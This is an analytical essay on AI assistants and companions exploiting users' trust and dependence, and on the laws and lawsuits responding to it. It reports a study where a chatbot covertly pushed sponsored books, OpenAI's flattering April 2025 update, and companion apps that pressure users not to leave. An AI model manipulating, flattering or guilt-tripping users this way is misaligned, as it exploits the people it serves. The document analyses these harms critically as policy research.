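Most people do not notice this kind of steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly chosen a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored".

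| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

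Labels made little difference to what people chose. The second and third rows are the most relevant to OpenAI's rules. When the chatbot only put sponsored books first, people chose one somewhat more often than the 20% expected from random choice, but not clearly more often than people using the search page. Letting the chatbot argue for sponsored books more than doubled the share of people who chose one. A company that really keeps advertisers out of its answers has therefore given up most of this power to influence people's choices.

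The participants lost little. Sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, and people were about equally likely to keep their book rather than take a dollar, whichever system they had used. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade. The same influence could be expensive if the product were worse or the purchase larger.

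These people also did not depend on the chatbot, which they had only just started using. The experiment exploited their trust, and supports a duty of loyalty towards anyone who asks an assistant for advice, whether or not they are attached to it. It is also more direct evidence that people often fail to notice self-serving advice than Jones and colleagues' experiments are. The result is not surprising, given an analysis of 121 randomised trials, cited in Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), in which AI was as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour.

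OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This doesn't show that the company is keeping its rules, because users might not notice if it broke them. Fewer than one in four of the people Salvi's chatbot was meant to persuade noticed any bias.

OpenAI can also change the rules whenever it wants. In 2024 Sam Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a last resort, but the first ones appeared less than two years later. Altman had not promised anything, and companies are free to change their minds, but this kind of discretion is what worries Pettit.

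### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI also released a model that, apparently by accident, told people what they wanted to hear. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, and users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible business ideas and endorsing reckless decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI published an unusually detailed explanation the following week. Among other changes, the update had given weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened the main signal keeping flattery in check. Before the release, its standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions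 and the favourable results. It relied on the results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The episode is good evidence that ordinary product development can produce flattery without anyone asking for it, but not that OpenAI was exploiting users, since it withdrew a version they had rated well. This case was easy to catch because the model changed overnight and its answers were absurd enough to become a joke. A model that became slightly more agreeable each month might please its users just as much and never attract attention. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude suggests that the problem is not limited to OpenAI, since Claude's users also gave high ratings to conversations that seemed to have misled them.

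### Developers' own measures, and who checks them

Developers also try to limit dependence. In August 2025 OpenAI added reminders that suggest a break during long sessions. In October it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI now counts more than 1.2 billion weekly users. If the share of users has not changed, about 1.8 million of them show such signs in a given week.

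OpenAI also defined how ChatGPT should respond to these people, for example by encouraging their relationships with others. It reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut the share of replies that didn't meet this standard by about 80%. In an automated test on difficult conversations, the updated model met the standard 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. This improvement is smaller, but it was measured against a different model and on different conversations.

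OpenAI then added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, and included a score for it in the system card, or safety report, released with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Testing matters because OpenAI had released an overly flattering model in April partly because it had no test for flattery. Publishing a score for every new model also makes it easier to notice if emotional reliance gets worse.

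However, OpenAI mostly checks its own figures. It decided what counts as unhealthy attachment, wrote the standard for a good reply, chose the difficult conversations and built the software that grades them. More than 170 mental health experts advised it, but the company recruited them. When experts judged the same replies, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Outsiders cannot recalculate the 0.15% without access to users' conversations. Anthropic's study of disempowerment in Claude has the same weakness. Both companies deserve some credit for publishing unflattering figures, and a developer that publishes nothing may have a worse problem.

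A model could also score well on safety tests and still encourage overreliance. Nguyen and colleagues point out that most of these tests evaluate one reply at a time, while overreliance can build up through replies that are each harmless. Every evening, just as the bus driver is about to leave for darts, a companion might tell him that it enjoys his company. A grader who sees only one of those replies will reasonably find nothing wrong with it.

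An independent auditor could draw its own sample of a company's data, apply its own definition of dependence and report only totals, so that nobody's conversations were published. It would also need to follow the same users for months to find out whether the people with the strongest attachment were using the product more and paying more for it.

### What would prove exploitation

The evidence that some companion apps use people's dependence against them is close to proof. Their replies keep people talking after they have said they want to leave, without adding to their enjoyment, and several of the apps earn more from longer use. It is not yet clear whether the companies knew the replies had this effect and kept them because of it. Internal test results, which a court could order the companies to hand over, would probably show whether they did. Meanwhile, anyone could repeat the audit by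 saying goodbye to each app 200 times. The audit's results have been public since August 2025, so a company whose companions still made users feel guilty half the times they said goodbye could hardly claim that it didn't know.

The experiments show that companies could use general-purpose assistants against their users, and advertising has given them more incentive to do so. There is no comparable public evidence that a leading developer has let advertisers influence its assistant's answers. A hidden bias would be hard to find by reading one conversation, but OpenAI's rules about which accounts carry ads suggest a test. Researchers could ask ChatGPT the same few hundred shopping questions from free accounts, which carry ads, and from subscriptions that do not. If ChatGPT recommended advertisers' products more often on the free accounts, and researchers could rule out differences between the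 models on each plan, that would be evidence that advertising had influenced its answers.

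## What stricter duties the law has imposed, and whether they work

New York, California and China brought rules for AI companions into force between November 2025 and July 2026, without waiting for proof that companies exploit their users. A stricter New York law for children takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | In force | Whom it protects | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | All users | Crisis plan, and regular notice that the companion is not human | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
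| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | All users, with extra duties to known minors | Crisis plan, and break reminders for minors | Injured users, at least $1,000 per violation |
| China, Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | All users, with extra duties to minors and older people | No inducing of dependence, time reminders, easy exit | Regulators, who can fine a company or stop its service |
| New York, Article 48 | 1 January 2027 | Under-18s and users of unknown age | No features from a list of twelve kinds | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |

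### Warnings and crisis plans

New York's first law, in *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), covers systems that simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking emotional questions unprompted and keeping up a conversation about the user's personal life. The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours after that.

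California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) imposes a similar crisis duty and requires operators to publish the details of their plan. Operators must tell adults that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If they know that a user is a minor, they must say that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.

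Suppose the retired bus driver talks to his companion from ten at night until two in the morning. In New York he would get a notice at ten and another at one, while in California he would probably get none, because he knows he is talking to a program. Neither state's law would prohibit the companion from generating messages that urge him to stay.

The two laws also differ on who can sue. Only the attorney general can sue in New York, while in California a user who suffers an actual injury from a violation can claim the greater of damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right has drawn attention because the claims could be large. But a teenager who never received a break reminder would find it hard to prove that the reminder would have prevented the injury.

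General-purpose assistants are more likely to be exempt from New York's law than from California's. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and the developer of an assistant used mostly for work could plausibly claim that exemption. California exempts a bot only if people use it solely for such purposes, so its law probably covers an assistant that checks spreadsheets but also comforts a grieving user. California's definition fits the problem better, because far more people in Kirk and colleagues' survey had used general-purpose assistants than companion products.

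An earlier version of SB 243 would have prohibited reward systems that encourage addictive engagement and required regular independent audits, according to a California Legislature committee analysis. The enacted text contains neither provision.

### Rules against dependence itself

China's Interim Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exempt work assistants, customer service and educational tools that do not involve such interaction. Providers must not "excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependency or addiction", or undermine users' relationships with other people, according to the English wording of Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

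That "or" is uncertain. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) translates it as "and". *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, restates the rule with only a comma there. If "or" is right, a company that made the bus driver dependent would break the rule even if his social life were unaffected. If "and" is right, a regulator might also have to show that the app had damaged his social life, for instance by keeping him from his darts match.

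Other articles are more precise. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a complete Japanese translation, includes these duties:

- A provider may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence (Article 10).
- It must remind every user to watch the time after each two hours of continuous use. If it finds that someone is becoming overly dependent, it must also display a prominent notice that the replies come from AI (Article 18).
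- It must stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and may not obstruct the user by continuing the interaction (Article 19).
- It must tell users in advance if it is going to close the service, or announce the closure promptly if advance notice is impossible (Article 20).

Article 19 prohibits the pleas that De Freitas and colleagues recorded when users said goodbye to companion apps. It is easy to enforce, because an inspector could repeat their test without reading users' conversations or judging their state of mind. It also names specific conduct, so American trade associations that want laws to do this would have little reason to call it vague.

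Enforcing the rules on dependence requires more monitoring of users. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described a draft that required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence. The final text drops that general requirement, but providers must still identify users at risk. If a user seems about to harm themselves, the provider must intervene and contact their guardian or emergency contact. Some users would welcome this, but others would stop telling the app how they feel.

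The measures also prohibit manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Han Kun thinks this could cover pressure to spend or invest, which would make it a limited duty of loyalty. The measures also ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors.

China's fines are low, at up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) in serious cases and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. New York's maximum fine of $15,000 a day would exceed the higher limit on the third day. The regulators' power to stop a service is a much greater threat to a large Chinese company.

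*价值嵌入与程序防御*, by the Fudan University researcher 辛 (2026), compares China's draft with the first New York and California laws. According to 辛, the American laws let users decide how close to get to a chatbot and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to shape the relationship. The contrast resembles the disagreement between people who would rely on free choice and people who think dependence creates duties.

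American states have since moved towards the Chinese approach to protecting children. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that New York's new Article 48 bans features that build emotional dependency in under-18s, as well as chatbots that pretend to be human or encourage self-harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the law covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies. A customer-service or research tool is exempt only if it cannot talk about anything else. Companies must also treat users as minors until they have checked their age. SB 243's extra duties to minors, by contrast, apply only if the operator knows a user is a minor, which gives the operator a reason not to ask users their age.

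California passed another group of laws in September 2026 that require chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Legislators had dropped audits from SB 243, and the new laws bring them back for children's safety. The laws also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

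The European Union has relied on more general rules. Its AI Act prohibits systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. These categories do not clearly cover loneliness after a bereavement. Han Kun reports that members of the European Parliament want to classify AI companions as high-risk, and that Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million. After a 2024 review of consumer law identified addictive design as a problem, the European Commission began preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address it. It had not become law by December 2026.

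### Lawsuits over deaths

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI character, killed himself. She argued that the app was defectively designed, and that the companies had been negligent and had failed to warn of its dangers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to continue.

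The judge declined, at that stage, to treat a language model's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Han Kun explains that the court also accepted that product liability could apply where the complaint concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. On negligence, the judge applied a Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take reasonable care. At this stage of a case, a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. The companies settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the boy's death.

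In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT fostered his psychological dependence, drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death. Their claims, too, rest on product liability and negligence. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to sources of help.

The leading ruling, Garcia, based the company's duty on the foreseeable risk of releasing the app, not on the user's dependence. The company would therefore have owed the boy reasonable care on his first evening, before he depended on the app. His attachment helped explain how the app had allegedly harmed him. A duty of this kind would not help a visually impaired user whose navigation app shut down after fair warning.

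A duty of ordinary care may protect some people whom a duty based on dependence would miss. In December 2025 the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's delusions before he killed her and himself. She was not the user, and nobody claims that she depended on the assistant. If the allegation is true, OpenAI would have failed to take ordinary care towards someone it could have foreseen harming.

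Levy reports that eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it broke consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. In such cases, a state usually does not have to prove that a company caused any particular death, which is the hardest thing to prove in the families' lawsuits.

### A statutory duty of care

*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that Congress should require chatbot companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, rather than leave these questions to lawsuits. Companies would have to show that they had taken these precautions by testing their products for child safety and publishing the results.

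It mainly argues that companies keep voluntary safeguards only as long as they suit the business. It cites leaked documents showing that Meta trained chatbots to message users first in order to "improve re-engagement and user retention". It also points out that teenagers can move from a careful company's chatbot to a careless one's, so one company's restraint protects only its own users. A duty to test also applies before anyone is hurt, whereas Garcia could sue only after her son had died.

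The strongest objection comes from the debate over the proposed Kids Online Safety Act, which included a similar duty of care. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed that duty because it expected platforms to remove lawful material on difficult subjects to avoid being sued. A chatbot company could likewise end every conversation in which a teenager mentioned self-harm, even if the teenager wanted to talk about a friend. The courts may share some of this concern. In 2024 a federal appeals court continued to block a California requirement that online businesses report on the risk of children seeing harmful material, finding that the requirement probably violated free speech. The proposal for published tests could face the same challenge.

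Part of the answer is to aim the duty at a chatbot's design, as the Florida court did. A rule about whether a chatbot messages a child first, or how it responds to a goodbye, need not limit the subjects the chatbot and child discuss. But users see a chatbot's design mainly in what it writes, so a company could argue that a message such as "please don't go" is speech. A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by listing the practices that breach the duty, as New York did in Article 48, and by stating that a company's chatbot may discuss suicide supportively.

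The proposal would cover only minors, so it would not protect the bus driver. Other federal bills have also tended to focus on children or particular kinds of product. In 2025, senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, and the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability to AI. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, at the end of November 2026 still no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to guard against harm to children.

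Adults would benefit more from the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Warner proposed in June 2026. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, providers of AI agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission, which would list those that met basic privacy and security standards. The bill would also ban agents that benefit their provider to the user's detriment, which brings it closer to a duty of loyalty than the state laws on companions. In August it was still a discussion draft with uncertain prospects in the Senate.

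### Whether reminders help

Han Kun expects people to be much less likely to become emotionally dependent once they clearly know they are talking to a machine. But participants in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial knew they were talking to AI, and those with warm models still became more attached. A notice can correct a false belief, but the bus driver likes talking to his companion even though he does not think it is human.

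In a February 2026 paper, two researchers warn that mandatory reminders could worsen distress in people who are already isolated (described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). Someone who is told late at night that he is not talking to a human may mainly be reminded that no human is available. The researchers think reminders can be useful in some contexts if companies word and time them carefully. Because the paper is an opinion piece and not a trial, it gives a reason to test reminders but does not establish how often they do harm.

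A company could run a simple test by randomly varying the wording and timing of its notices, then comparing how long people kept talking, how they felt and whether they contacted anyone else the next day. Neither SB 243 nor New York's Article 47 requires such a test.

Break prompts address the length of a conversation more directly. The one OpenAI introduced in August 2025 reads "is this a good time for a break?", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's New 'Break Reminders' Aim to Protect Users from ChatGPT Overdependence*. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths (2015) studied similar prompts in online gambling, which appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on a slot machine. Only 0.67% of players stopped after a plain message, and 1.39% stopped after one that also told them few people played that long. Chatbot users may be easier to interrupt than gamblers, but a prompt they can dismiss with one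 tap is unlikely to change a two-year habit.

Three hours is also a long time to wait for a break reminder. Someone who talks to a companion for 50 minutes five times a day spends over four hours with it but might never see a reminder, depending on how a court interprets "continuing" interactions. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged only a few minutes a day. The reminders will therefore mostly reach very heavy users, who may need help most but are probably the least likely to respond to a pop-up.

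### Time limits, age checks and crisis plans

A compulsory limit is harder to ignore than a prompt, but people can get around it. In 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined playing records from more than two billion Chinese accounts and found no evidence that heavy gaming became less common afterwards. They could not separate children's accounts from adults', so they could have missed a fall among children. Children may also have played on their parents' accounts. It therefore isn't safe to assume that a limit on chatbot sessions will work just because the law requires it.

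Age checks can also send people elsewhere. When some American states required them for pornography sites, David Lang and colleagues (2025) found that searches for the largest site that complied with the laws fell by 51%. Searches for a leading site that did not comply rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24%. Teenagers who want a romantic companion could move to an app that ignores the law. This is a reason to enforce the rules against small foreign apps as well as ChatGPT, although those apps are the hardest to police.

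Age checks also reduce adults' privacy, which New York tries to limit. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that companies must offer several ways to prove one's age, including one that does not require a government identity document, and must delete the data afterwards. The law is not yet in force, so it is too early to know how many adults will refuse the check and accept the children's version.

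Crisis plans have a clearer purpose, because a suicidal user may need a phone number immediately, but having a plan does not guarantee that it works. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites tests that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, ran in October 2026, nine months after SB 243 took effect. In those tests, ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably recommend a hotline or a professional to teenagers in crisis.

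From July 2027, California will require operators to report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. The number will be hard to interpret. An increase could mean that the company became better at noticing distress, that its users became more distressed, or that its software sent the hotline number to more people who did not need it. Regulators would learn more by giving each chatbot the same test conversations every year and publishing how often it responded properly. China's rules require large providers to report to the authorities on how long people use their services, which could reveal whether use fell after July 2026, but they do not require anyone to publish the reports.

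### What Chinese users lost

The most visible effect of China's rules so far is that companies have withdrawn AI companions. Stanciuc reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) that Doubao, ByteDance's general-purpose assistant, told users on 3 July that it would switch off their custom characters on 15 July. Alibaba's Qwen gave users six days' notice before switching off the characters they had created. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June. Users protested about losing their chat histories.

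The rules did not require this. They allow companions for adults, and *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) notes that Doubao directed its users to a separate companion app. The companies apparently chose to remove the feature from their main assistants rather than make it comply. One advantage may be that people who open an assistant to fix a spreadsheet will be less likely to drift into a relationship with it. But some of the attached users the law was meant to protect had less than a week to say goodbye.

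Article 20 did little to prevent this because it requires notice but sets no minimum period. The measures give users a right to copy their conversations, and Doubao kept the data available until 15 October, but users cannot continue a conversation with a copy. The regulators published the rules three months before they took effect, so they could have required companies to warn users within the first few weeks. They could also have let adults keep existing characters for a fixed period while banning new ones, provided that the old characters no longer pleaded with users to stay.
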